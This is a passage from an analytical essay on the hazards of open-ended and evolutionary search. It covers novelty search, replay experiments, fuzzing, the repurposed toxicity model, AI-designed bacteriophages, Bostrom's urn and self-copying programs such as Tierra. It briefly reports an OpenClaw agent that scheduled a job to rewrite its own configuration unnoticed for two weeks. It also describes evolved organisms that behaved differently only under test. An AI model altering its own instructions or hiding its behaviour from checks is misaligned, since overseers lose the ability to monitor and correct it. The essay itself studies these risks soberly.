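Hughes and colleagues recognise that people can only learn so much. They imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles and starting to forget the earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule. Under their definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from its artefacts, even if it keeps producing them. The definition therefore excludes the situation in which human reviewers would be least able to judge those artefacts.

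A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. If reviewers approve one finished robot controller, their approval still holds when the search moves on to other controllers. But if they approve the search itself after inspecting its first thousand products, they are assuming that later products will resemble those, even though novelty search is designed to move away from what it has already produced.

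Sheth and colleagues also give an example in which the approved system itself changed. An agent running on OpenClaw, a system for autonomous AI agents, reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. An approval given on the first day would have been out of date by the second week. This is good evidence for checking repeatedly, but it comes from an agent that rewrote its own instructions, not from a search that had reached unfamiliar territory.

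### Can a search be fast, novel and safe?

Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety. Speed is how fast a system generates artefacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system respects constraints and avoids harm. According to the paper, nobody can maximise all three at once, and improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

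The second claim is much stronger than the first. Suppose a search wastes half its time on near-duplicates of things it has already found. If an engineer removes the duplicates, the search will generate distinct artefacts faster, and they will be more original on average, without obviously being less safe. Even if speed, originality and safety trade off at some limit, a particular system may be far from it. The claim also seems to fail for harmless products. The knot-drawing search can run as fast as the hardware allows, because no drawing is dangerous, however original it is.

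The paper supports the trade-off with the example of OpenClaw rather than deriving it. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures fit the idea that the system grew faster than it could be secured, but there is no slower or less varied registry to compare them with. A registry that grew over five years might have had just as many vulnerabilities for its size. User growth also measures how fast people adopted the system, which isn't what the paper means by speed.

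If the amount of human review is fixed, there is a trade-off between speed, novelty and oversight. Suppose a search produces 20 artefacts a week and reviewers have 40 hours to check them. If each check takes two hours, they can check everything. If the artefacts become so unfamiliar that each check takes four hours, they can check only ten, and must either slow the search down or let half of its products through unchecked. But with twice as many reviewers, or a tool that halved the checking time, they could check everything without making the search slower or its products less novel.

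Sheth and colleagues use the triangle mainly to argue that designers should make such choices openly and adjust them to the application. They would accept weaker guarantees for art and games than for drug discovery. That advice is sound even if the triangle does not always hold.

### Running the search again

Another way to predict what a search will produce is to run it many times and look at the usual results. This works only if the results have something in common across runs.

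Biologists have argued about this since 1989, when Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" by rewinding evolution to some point in the distant past and letting it run again. He thought that any replay would turn out very differently and was unlikely to produce anything like humans. Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence, as *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* recounts. He argued that life has a limited set of niches to fill and that the problems they pose have only so many engineering solutions, so evolution keeps finding the same ones.

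*Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* explains that Gould used the word "contingency" in two senses. He meant that chance events can send evolution along different paths from the same starting point, and also that some outcomes can happen only if particular events came first. Pure chance can't be forecast, but if an outcome depends on an earlier event, someone who knows about that event can watch for it.

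Ecoffet and colleagues considered evidence on how predictable evolution is from isolated places such as Australia, from species that independently evolved similar traits, and from laboratory evolution. Citing a 2018 review by Blount, Lenski and Losos, they called the evidence nuanced and saw no straightforward conclusion. They proposed running an open-ended search for a fixed time, splitting it into several copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. Earlier researchers had studied chance and history in evolutionary algorithms, but not with safety in mind or in recent open-ended searches.

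*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes an earlier, similar experiment with bacteria. One laboratory population of *E. coli* had unexpectedly evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Blount and colleagues revived frozen samples of its ancestors and let them evolve again. Later samples were more likely to evolve the ability again, because they already carried some of the mutations that helped it evolve.

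Ferguson and Lalejini did the same with small computer programs that had to classify a number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. They evolved 1,000 separate populations of 500 programs for 200 generations, and only three solved the task. For each of those three, they restarted evolution 100 times from every generation before the solution, using different random seeds, for a total of roughly 37,000 replays.

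In one population, the chance of success jumped from 1 to 40 per cent between generations 38 and 39, while the best program's score stayed at 75 per cent. By generation 57, nearly every replay succeeded, 18 generations before the original population found a solution. In a second population, the chance rose from 5 to 62 per cent while the best score rose only from 75 to 76 per cent. Scores can therefore be a poor warning that a search is close to producing a correct program, or a harmful one.

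Ferguson and Lalejini point out that replays can't guide a search while it runs, because they take longer than letting the search finish. A replay run to look for hazards can also produce one, such as the recipe for a poison, so these replays are useful only if people can contain what they produce.

This search had a fixed target. In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) come closest to running the proposed experiment in worlds built for open-ended evolution. To test a new measure of complexity, they saved the exact state of a simulated world and restarted it several times with different random events. In Flow-Lenia, where blobs of matter move, merge and split, the restarted copies soon differed about as much as worlds with different rules do. But Particle Life++, a world of interacting particles,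 soon settled back into the same pattern even after strong random disturbances.

So there is no general answer to how far copies diverge, even among artificial worlds. Unlike novelty search, neither of these worlds has an archive or a rule for selecting parents. Researchers have run every part of the experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, but apparently nobody has forked POET, a novelty search or the Darwin Gödel Machine to see whether the copies produce different hazards.

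Language models make such studies harder. A conventional evolutionary program repeats itself exactly when given the same random seed, which allowed Ferguson and Lalejini to pick out interesting runs first and record them in detail later. *AgentGA* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search driven by coding agents, states that its runs cannot be replayed from a seed. It also shows two chains of work diverging after slightly different starts, but labels the diagram an illustration, not a measurement. Researchers could still save the files partway through such a run and start several copies from them, but they would have to decide beforehand to save everything.

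### The exact artefact and its class

Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, suggests that both sides of the argument over Gould's tape can be partly right. Individual mutations are unpredictable, but evolution is somewhat predictable at higher levels over long periods. Similar traits have often evolved in separate groups of animals, plants and yeasts through independent mutations in the same genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) reports that the viruses' history affected their genes but not their observable traits.

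Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, found a similar pattern in programs written by a language model. The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a game in which each tries to crash the others inside a simulated computer. In each round, the search looked for a warrior that could beat all the previous champions. The researchers ran the search 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 warriors written by people. Over the rounds, champions from separate runs became more alike in how well they did against each human-written opponent, while their code stayed just as varied. The effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers pooled many runs.

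They also tried to predict a warrior's success from its code without running it. A simple statistical model accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how many human-written warriors a program could beat or tie with. That is impressive, given that a tiny change to the code can reverse the result of a battle. But the model would be a poor safety screen, since it left more than half of the variation unexplained.

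Safety often requires only this second kind of prediction. A laboratory doesn't need to know which molecule a search will propose next if it can be confident that the molecule won't be toxic. Sometimes the set-up of a search justifies such confidence. Warriors are written in an imaginary language and run on an imaginary machine, so Kumar and colleagues can be sure that none will run on a real computer, even though they can't predict what the next one will do. This kind of guarantee is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, as shown by the five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents' programs.

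Prediction also has a theoretical limit. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove that any computable system with open-ended evolution in their strong sense must be undecidable. Roughly, this means no algorithm can determine in every case which of the system's future states will be well adapted. The proof concerns systems whose complexity never stops growing, which no existing search achieves. It also does not rule out establishing particular facts about a system, such as that its programs have no network access.

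Where the set-up offers no guarantee, people have to rely on repeated test runs or on judgement. Test runs can easily miss rare outcomes. Only three in 1,000 of Ferguson and Lalejini's populations solved their task. If a hazard were equally rare, 100 test runs would have about a 74 per cent chance of missing it (0.997^100), and it would take about 1,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

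People can misjudge even a simple question about what a search will produce. Antoine Cully's team assumed that no robot could walk with all its feet off the ground, which ruled out a whole class of gaits, but one robot did it by walking on its elbows. A prediction can also be correct but cover the wrong class of outcomes. An engineer could be almost certain that a search will return faster dosing code that passes the hospital's tests, without knowing whether the code will give unusual patients the wrong dose. That is also a question about a class of outcomes, but rerunning the search won't answer it unless somebody thinks to test for those patients.

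## How could a search that wants nothing produce something dangerous?

If the hospital's dosing code kills a patient, the search will have finished long before then. The search only returned a file. Engineers trusted the tests, a manager approved the update, and nurses connected the pumps. Harm can occur this way whenever someone builds, runs or publishes what a search has found. It can also occur while the search is still trying out candidates, whether or not anyone ever uses the candidate it selects.

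### Somebody puts the result to use

Before the dosing code can hurt anyone, the search has to generate a faulty version, that version has to pass the tests, and someone has to install it on pumps that treat patients whom the fault would harm. Nobody needs to be malicious, because the engineers install the code for its speed and get the fault with it. Similarly, a chemist might make a new molecule because it looks like a good painkiller, without knowing that it also destroys the liver.

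Publishing works a little differently, because the person who releases an artefact may never use it. For example, a company might post its whole archive of candidate drugs online, including those it rejected as too poisonous, and a reader might have a use for the poisons even though the company doesn't.

People can intervene at many points along this route. They choose what the search generates and what the tests cover, and they decide whether to build, install or publish the result. The protection this gives depends on how carefully they check. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve mostly did not read its longer programs, and a long run of good results gives people less reason to start reading them.

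### The test does the damage

A search can also cause harm while testing its candidates. Suppose a city lets a program tune its traffic lights on live streets. The program tries each timing for ten minutes at a junction and scores it by the number of vehicles that get through. One timing gives pedestrians too few seconds to cross. It may score well, since cars get a longer green light, or it may score badly and be discarded. Whatever its score, a car may have hit someone during the test.

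A candidate can do harm during the search only if it affects something outside the test before anyone stops the trial. Inspecting the final result doesn't prevent this harm, because a different candidate caused it. People act mainly before the run begins, when they decide where the candidates will run, what they can affect and what will halt them. After that, thousands of candidates may take effect without anyone approving them individually.

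This route also exposes people to far more candidates. Klarna's run went through nearly 6,000 programs, and presumably only a few went into service. If the company had tested every candidate on real payments, its customers would have been exposed to all of them.

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues thought that open-ended search in the real world was too expensive to be practical, and that many of the near-term risks came from unexpected failures when people moved its products from simulation to reality. That still seems reasonable for robots, which are expensive to break. But a search over programs is already testing them in the real world if its evaluator runs them on a networked computer. The examples so far are minor. The program that deleted the text files and the five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents both did so during evaluation.

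The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes a much worse test, though it had nothing to do with computer search. In 1954, American scientists set off a new kind of thermonuclear bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. They had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had correctly predicted a very large explosion, but they learned that they had its size wrong when they set off the bomb.

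Ecoffet and colleagues use the term *selective discovery* for finding good candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. They suggest studying it harmlessly by having novelty search find as many new behaviours as possible without once testing a robot controller that crashes into a wall. This is hard because novelty search runs each candidate to determine its behaviour. A program could try to predict crashes from earlier candidates, but such predictions are least reliable for candidates unlike the earlier ones, which are the ones novelty search favours.

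### How many hazards get through?

A simple formula helps with the first route. Let N be the number of artefacts a search produces, h the share of them that are hazardous, and m the share of hazardous artefacts that screening misses. Then

expected number of hazards missed = N × h × m

With a million artefacts (N), one hazard per million (h) and a miss rate of 10 per cent (m), the expected number of missed hazards is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the artefacts are independent, the chance that at least one hazard gets through is 1 − (1 − h × m)^N, or about 9.5 per cent. These results are very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions.

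| Artefacts (N) | Hazardous share (h) | Miss rate (m) | Expected number missed | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

These numbers are invented, and the most important one, h, is the hardest to estimate. The formula shows that a fast enough search will produce hazards often, even if each output is unlikely to be hazardous. It is not evidence that any actual search has a 10 per cent chance of releasing something terrible. It also counts all hazards equally, whether a slightly faulty spreadsheet or a lethal pathogen.

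For the second route, N is the number of candidates tested, and m is the share of hazardous candidates that nobody stops before their trial. If the trial is the only check, m is 100 per cent.

Many artefacts of an evolutionary search are altered copies of the same ancestor, so they are not independent. Suppose hazards come in families of 100 close relatives, and the screen either catches a whole family or misses it. The expected number missed is still 0.1, but the chance that any hazard gets through falls to about 0.1 per cent, and when that happens, 100 get through at once. If the danger is a recipe that someone could copy, one missed hazard may be as bad as 100, so clustering lowers the risk for a given h.

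Inheritance can also raise m. If the search chooses parents from the artefacts that pass the screen, only the hazards that it missed have offspring. Those offspring tend to inherit whatever made the hazards hard to detect. Charles Ofria's organisms, for example, evolved to replicate slowly only during his test. A miss rate that engineers measured on the first thousand artefacts may therefore be far too low for the last thousand.

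### Why a search for novelty can raise the share

For novelty search, estimating h as the share of all possible designs that are hazardous can be wrong by a huge factor. In the long run, under favourable conditions, the search spreads evenly over behaviours, and very few designs may produce a given behaviour.

Suppose that 1,000 of a billion possible designs, or one in a million, are hazardous. Suppose also that behaviour is divided into 100 kinds, and that one kind contains all the hazardous designs and no others. A program that generates 10,000 designs at random would produce 0.01 hazardous ones on average. A search that spreads 10,000 designs evenly across the 100 kinds would produce 100, because one design in every 100 would come from the hazardous kind. If screening misses 10 per cent of hazardous designs, the expected number that get through rises from 0.001 with the random program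 to 10 with the even search.

Part of this effect applies to all working designs, whether or not they are dangerous. Most random designs do nothing, so pressure that leads a search away from them also leads it towards designs that work, some of which are hazardous.

The effect depends on what the search measures. If toxic and harmless molecules have the same measured features, covering those features evenly doesn't favor the toxic ones. The search also has to be able to reach hazardous results. Once the archive contains a hazard, close copies of it score poorly for novelty, so novelty search is more likely to find many different hazards than many versions of one.

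Novelty is not the only way to raise h. A search for fast dosing code has a fixed score, and leaving out the calculation for unusual patients may be one of the easiest ways to save time. If so, this dangerous omission raises the score, and the search will concentrate on programs that have it.

### Thousands of flaws found without an agent

The largest real example comes from software security. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it breaks. Coverage-guided fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and makes altered copies. Separate software detects crashes and memory errors.

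Suppose a program reads image files and checks that the first four bytes are correct before doing anything else. A random file passes this check about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, a file with the first byte right gets slightly further into the code than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it. Each byte then takes about 256 tries if the fuzzer varies the right one, so all four take about 1,000. If the program checks all four bytes at once, a partly correct file gets no further than any other, and the fuzzer loses this advantage.

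OSS-Fuzz is Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Five months after its launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that it was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. If it had kept up that rate for all five months, it would have found about one bug for every 1.5 trillion inputs. This is not exactly h, because many inputs can trigger the same bug, but it shows how a tiny share of an enormous N can still produce many bugs. According to Google, as of May 2025 OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

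Coverage-guided fuzzing belongs with novelty search on the grid of objective and agency. It favors inputs that reach new code, has no fixed target, and is not an agent. The people who run it want to find bugs, but the rule for choosing which inputs to mutate need not refer to bugs. Fuzzing is therefore the best evidence that a search without a goal of its own can produce many dangerous things, since an input that makes a program overwrite its own memory may be the first half of a cyberattack.

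The flaws were already in the software, though, so the fuzzer produced only knowledge of them. That knowledge mostly did good because it reached people who could repair the software. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that designers of open-ended search might learn from the security community's efforts to disclose flaws responsibly. Fuzzers can also cause harm by the second route. Fuzzing a hospital's live server could crash it, so engineers normally run fuzzers on copies of a program.

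### A score turned upside down

The best-known warning about automated discovery comes from chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, ran for a talk on misuse at an arms control conference. The company's software normally penalised molecules that it predicted to be toxic. Its researchers made the software reward toxicity instead, but didn't make any of the molecules it generated. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even worse.

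A person gave this search a precise objective to see what a malicious user could do, so it didn't find poisons by accident, though people sometimes cite it as an example of that. It is a case of optimising a fixed score, and the danger is misuse. We can't estimate from the 40,000 molecules how many an unaltered search would have produced, because the normal version steered away from them.

The case shows that an ordinary research tool could easily find the hazardous molecules, and that it normally avoided them because its score penalized toxicity. It also shows that a good predictor of toxicity is dangerous in itself. A company needs one to avoid making poisons, but anyone who has one can use it to look for them.

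Urbina and colleagues recommended offering access to such models through a controlled interface, with code and data available on request. They also recommended a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes, and better ethical training for science students. King's College London quotes their admission that, in decades of using computers to improve health, the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

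### New viruses under safeguards

Chemists never made the toxic molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. A later biology project tested its designs in the laboratory. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) describes using AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. The researchers tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. Each of the 16 differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations, and 13 had mutations that do not appear in any known natural sequence. One was different enough to count as a new species by some standards.

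About one in 18 of the tested designs worked, which is a high rate for viral genomes. The researchers later wrote in the journal *Science* that a single mutation can make even the simplest genome fail. They had filtered thousands of candidates to choose the 285 they tested, so these were not a random sample. Even so, a model that has learned from nature can evidently produce working biological designs far more often than blind variation would.

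This project was not open-ended search, because the researchers wanted a phage that resembled a well-studied one and infected a particular harmless laboratory strain of bacteria. They also describe generating and filtering designs more than a loop that breeds new designs from its own results. On the grid, the project has an objective but no agent in the process that generates designs. It is relevant because what it produced was both new and physically real.

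The researchers also deliberately kept the work narrow. They used only harmless bacteria and worked inside dedicated containment equipment. All 16 phages grew only on the intended strain and a close relative, not on six other strains. The models' training data left out viruses that infect humans, and Arc Institute says the models therefore cannot generate human viral sequences.

Outside experts are less sure that such measures will be enough. Pappas points out in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the safeguards were largely voluntary. Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation told her that nobody yet knows how a model's training data translate into what it can do, which makes it hard to be confident about what it cannot do. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports a similar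 warning from Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote that governance has not caught up with the ability to compose viral genomes. They recommended keeping sensitive viral sequences out of training data and said nobody should try to generate genomes for viruses that infect humans, animals or plants.

None of this means a pandemic virus is the next step. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* states that the study does not show AI can design one.

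### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom makes the most general argument that discovery is dangerous when nobody can predict its results. He compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. So far nobody has pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since humanity has never been especially careful, and he notes that we cannot uninvent a technology.

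His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb needs kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but the physicists who discovered the chain reaction did not know beforehand how hard it would be.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the world has limited power to prevent crimes, limited ability to solve global problems together, and people with a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss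 of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The argument doesn't require whoever draws from the urn to want anything, so it applies to an automated search as well as to a scientist. But most of the dangers Bostrom describes also require people to act after the discovery. In one type, a technology gives individuals the power of mass destruction, and a few of them use it. In another, it gives powerful states a reason to strike first. In a third, many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the damage adds up. An open-ended search could contribute to this third type by finding a cheaper industrial process with a small harmful side effect, which every factory then adopts. The remaining type, which he calls Type-0, is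 the only one in which the discovery leads to disaster by accident, through a hidden risk that the people involved have misjudged.

An automated search can also produce a design without anyone learning about it, whereas drawing a ball from the urn combines the two. If a program generates a dangerous design and deletes it before anyone reads it, the ball has in effect gone back into the urn. Nobody has learned anything from that search, though someone else may later run a similar one.

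Our record of safe draws doesn't show that a much faster search would be safe. Suppose humanity has made a million inventions without drawing a black ball. If the draws were random, as many as three balls in a million could still be black, because a run of a million safe draws would then have about a 5 per cent chance. The risk would be small over the next ten draws but much larger for a machine that makes another million in a month. This estimate is also too optimistic, because nobody would be left to record a draw that wiped out humanity.

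Milan Ćirković doubts that inventions are random draws. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he accepts the urn for thought experiments but finds it "quite suspicious" as a model of the real world, where technologies depend on one another in ways that people can study. He proposes mapping the space of possible technologies, finding the black balls and leaving them in the urn. Bostrom moves partway towards this view. He admits that developing safer technologies first makes no sense in the original urn, because every colour comes as a complete surprise, and he suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour.

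This criticism of the urn as a picture of search is reasonable, since every method in use builds on earlier results instead of picking blindly. It is less clear that a map would make open-ended search safe. MAP-Elites maps its space, but it can fill in a cell only by generating a candidate that belongs there. The drug company's software also had a map of sorts in its predictions of toxicity, and those predictions made it easy to misuse.

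David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, so that interacting failures can cause a catastrophe. He thinks the focus on single terrible inventions leaves out this danger. The formula N × h × m also leaves it out, because it counts hazards one at a time. If hospitals, banks and power companies all install code that a search has optimised and nobody understands, each program might be safe alone but dangerous in combination with the others.

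Other critics object to Bostrom's remedy, which in some cases would be constant worldwide surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that there may be black balls in Bostrom's urn but rejects surveillance as unhelpful. That dispute matters for policy, but it barely affects the worry about dangerous discoveries.

### Does a search go only where its evaluator can see?

A search can move only towards differences that its evaluator registers. This may mean that an aimless search will never find a hazard that nobody is measuring, and fuzzing gives some support for that. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which critical bugs survived despite long coverage by OSS-Fuzz. One was GStreamer, which opens audio and video files on many Linux computers. In December 2024, a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it.

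The Hacker News (2024) reports an even older flaw, probably two decades old, in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fuzzing a library requires small programs, called fuzz targets, that pass the inputs to particular functions. Google said that no existing target written by a human could have found this flaw. It had begun using language models to write new targets, which let the fuzzers reach more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. The evaluator does limit what a search can find, but people can extend that limit by improving the evaluator. Google also warned that a line of code may still contain bugs after a fuzzer has run it.

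The limit applies only to the properties a search selects for, and artefacts have many others. The hospital's tests don't cover unusual patients, so the search is under no pressure either to harm or to protect them. When an evaluator doesn't measure a hazard, the search is less likely to be steered towards it, but people are more likely to miss it if it turns up anyway.

### Isn't misuse the likelier danger?

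Someone who wants a poison would probably search for one directly, as the drug company's researchers showed is possible, and switch off the screening rather than run a novelty search and wait. There is also evidence that people try. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The disclosure shows intent, or at least suspicious interest, but doesn't show that any of these users could have succeeded.

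The objection seems right for chemical and biological weapons. An accidental disaster would require a search to propose something very harmful, someone to make it without realising the danger, and enough people to be exposed before anybody noticed. Drug developers test new molecules on cells and animals before giving them to people, so they would catch most such accidents early, whereas a malicious user would want to continue after learning that a molecule was harmful.

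The comparison is different for software because few people would want to sabotage a dosing pump, while many engineers want faster code and have the authority to install it. They might do something dangerous for the ordinary reason that a search saves them time. Checking who uses a search might stop a poisoner but not the hospital's engineer, who would pass every such check.

Misuse and accident also overlap. A well-meaning group can run an aimless search and publish everything it finds, and a malicious reader can then use the findings to cause harm. The search was dangerous because of what it made available, although the reader had a goal.

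### When is a design harmless until someone uses it?

A file that describes a molecule can't poison anyone unless someone makes the molecule. Gavi similarly says the phage study matters because its genomes worked when somebody physically created them. Making a risky biological design requires materials, equipment and skill, and each of these gives other people a chance to refuse. This is a strong reason not to treat a long list of hazardous designs as a disaster.

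How easily people can stop a dangerous design from being used depends on what the search produces. Companies that make molecules or DNA to order have a chance to block a design before it is made, but Urbina and colleagues found few if any checks to prevent chemical companies from making new toxic agents. Pappas reports that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins got past the screening that DNA suppliers use, until researchers patched it. Software may not go through any such check. If a company's system automatically installs whichever program scores best, the program can go into use without anyone approving it.

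The phages also illustrate an exception to the assumption that each use needs a user. The researchers tested whether mixtures of their phages could overcome bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one. Some mixtures did, but the phages that broke through were mosaics of two or three designs, which had formed by recombination while the phages multiplied in the bacteria. None of these mosaics was among the 16 phages the researchers had characterised.

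## What changes when the products copy themselves?

The mosaic phages were new designs that no person or program had proposed. They arose because phages copy themselves and material from different phages can mix during copying. Somebody has to make more of a listed molecule each time it is used to poison people, but an artefact that copies itself needs to be released only once, and its copies can keep changing afterwards.

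Natural selection requires that copies differ from one another, that they pass on their differences, and that some of the differences affect how many copies survive. It doesn't require anyone to score the copies or even know that they exist. Suppose that each copy of a program becomes 1.1 copies on average by the next day, and that one copy in a million carries a change that raises this to 1.2. If growth continues at these rates, half of all the copies will carry the change after about 159 days.

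Anything that leaves more copies can spread in this way. If programs multiply faster by using up a hospital's processor time, programs that use a lot of it will become more common, although nothing in them represents the hospital. The harm requires no intent. (Selection may not strictly need copying either. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues from simulations that it can act on things that never reproduce. But survival alone doesn't turn one harmful program into a million.)

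### Parasites in a closed world

Tierra shows how much can follow from copying and mutation alone. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes setting aside a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions and putting in a single 80-instruction program, which he called the ancestor. All it could do was copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted their addresses to get its length, and reserved a free block of that length. It then copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, released the copy to run independently, and began again.

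The system gave every program short turns on the processor. Once memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest first, though errors moved a program closer to deletion. The system also flipped a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differed from their parents. It did not score programs on anything they achieved.

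Parasites usually appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions executed. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110, so flipping one bit could turn the first marker into the second. A program with that mutation measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, because it stopped at the false end marker, and produced a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine. This parasite could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. When the parasite called a copying routine, the system found the nearest one, in a neighbour, and used it to copy the parasite.

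The parasite's code, read section by section, explains everything the parasite does. The parasite makes the same call whether or not a host is nearby, so it fails the test for a goal-directed agent.

The parasites' small size gave them an advantage, and they multiplied until hosts became scarce. Most parasites then had no copying routine within reach and made errors, so the reaper deleted them and the hosts recovered. Evolution produced 79-instruction programs that resisted the 45-instruction parasites, and later a 51-instruction parasite that could live among those programs.

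Hyper-parasites exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. The parasites died out. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only in clusters, by passing control between neighbours. Cheaters of 27 instructions followed, which sat between these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

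Ray had designed none of these relationships into the ancestor. He argued that programs that copy themselves in effect invent their own fitness functions, because what helps one program depends on what the others do. He also quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices of this kind "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", since their standards might diverge from ours.

Tierra stayed contained because its programs ran only on a virtual computer, which was simulated in software on a real one. On the real computer they were data, and Ray considered them no more threatening than a word processor's text file. He chose this design partly because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses or worms whose constantly changing code would make them hard to eradicate.

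Ray relied on a barrier he had built, but he also thought that evolution in real machine code might not get far anyway. Almost any random change breaks such code, whereas he had designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation. The computer viruses of his day could copy themselves, but he thought it unlikely that they could evolve.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote the first replicator himself, but replicators can also arise from random code. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each string as a program. In every round, the system paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and split it in two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and there was no fitness function. In 40 per cent of 1,000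 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

Self-copiers also took over in about half the runs in which the researchers switched off random mutation and fixed the sequence of pairings. But no self-copier appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although handwritten ones spread quickly. The shortest the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

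Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, has since revised this. The team built a detector that recognises a self-copier before it has spread. The soup went through about 5 million programs before producing its first self-copier. Drawing strings completely at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes came from working instructions. Interaction between programs therefore mattered because it let self-copiers take over, not because it was especially helpful in finding them.

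Finding a self-copier and letting it spread are different safety problems. A search over short programs may produce self-copiers fairly often, but this has few consequences if each program can write only to its own space.

Researchers can also give such a soup tasks. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used 524,288 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80 microprocessor, which they ran in an emulator. They divided the programs among 32 niches and assigned each niche a polynomial to calculate. Programs that gave correct answers on three test inputs normally had a 70 to 100 per cent chance of interacting with another program, depending on how quickly they finished, while the others had a 30 per cent chance. The system never copied programs, so a program that solved its task still had to copy itself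 to spread.

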